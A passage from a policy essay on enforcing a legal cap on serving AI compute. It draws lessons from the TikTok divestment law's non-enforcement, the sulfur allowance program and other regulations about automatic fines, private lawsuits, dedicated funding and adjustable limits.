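The United States recently failed to enforce a law that both houses of Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by January 19, 2025. App stores and hosting companies that kept supporting the app after that without a sale could owe $5,000 per user, or in theory up to $850 billion for its 170 million American users.

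President Trump took office the day after the deadline and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times. The law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. But it left enforcement to the attorney general, who assured Apple, Google and other companies that they would face no penalties. Meta would have gained customers if TikTok had disappeared, but the law gave competitors no right to sue over violations. ByteDance handed control of the American business to a new joint venture in January 2026, a year late, and kept a stake of just under 20%.

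Trump had little reason to fear a public backlash, because support for a ban had already fallen. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults supported one in March 2023, 38% that fall, 32% in the summer of 2024 and 34% in early 2025. Most of the drop came before Congress passed the law, and so before anyone lost access. Opposition rose less, from 22% to 32%, as more people became unsure.

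A drop proportional to the one from 50% to 34% would reduce the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast from 64% to about 44%. A serving cap might lose less support, because it wouldn't take a popular app away entirely. But it would affect every chatbot at once, and a new president could stop enforcing it as easily as Trump did unless someone else could sue to have it enforced.

### What makes a limit last

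The sulfur program relied much less on officials' willingness to sue. Monitors measured each plant's emissions continuously, and a company that exceeded its allowances owed $2,000 for every extra ton, without a lawsuit to establish the amount. An allowance cost $273 in the EPA's 2004 auction, so buying one was much cheaper than paying the fine. Schmalensee and Stavins report that nearly 100% of plants complied.

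A serving cap would need similarly large automatic fines. Suppose a unit of AI service sells for 1.56 under the cap and costs 0.27 to provide, as in the earlier example with realistic profit margins. A company would then earn 1.29 on each unit it serves illegally. If regulators detect every violation, a fine slightly above 1.29 per unit removes the profit from cheating. If they detect only half, the fine has to exceed 2.58. Regulators would catch far fewer violations in a data center they didn't know about, so large fines can't replace a reliable register of chips.

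Even an automatic fine doesn't help if a president orders officials not to collect it. Companies with permits would then have a reason to object, because every rival that serves AI without permits makes theirs worth less. Congress could let them sue those rivals directly, much as the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters. No equally strong group defended the phaseout of methyl bromide. The sociologist Brian Gareau points to a lack of economic incentives in the United States to give up the chemical, whereas DuPont had expected to profit from replacing CFCs.

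Inspectors also need money that doesn't depend on support from Congress every year. The tobacco levy went into a dedicated fund, and a fee on serving permits could too. In the earlier example of a market worth $51 billion a quarter, a fee of 1% of the rent would raise about $900 million a year. That is more than 30 times the budget requested for CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. Congress could still divert the money, but only by changing the law.

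Permit holders stop defending a limit if their permits become worthless. Sulfur allowances sold for more than $1,200 in 2005 and 56 cents in the EPA's 2012 auction. Scientists had found that sulfur pollution was far more harmful to health than Congress had thought in 1990, but the acid rain program gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap. The agency tried to do so under another part of the Clean Air Act, but a court rejected its plan in 2008. The government then set limits for individual states, which left little demand for the national allowances. Pollution continued to fall, but the allowances that companies had saved lost most of their value. A cap on AI would need adjusting much more often, because better software can do more work with the same computing power. Congress would therefore have to specify who may change the total, and by how much.
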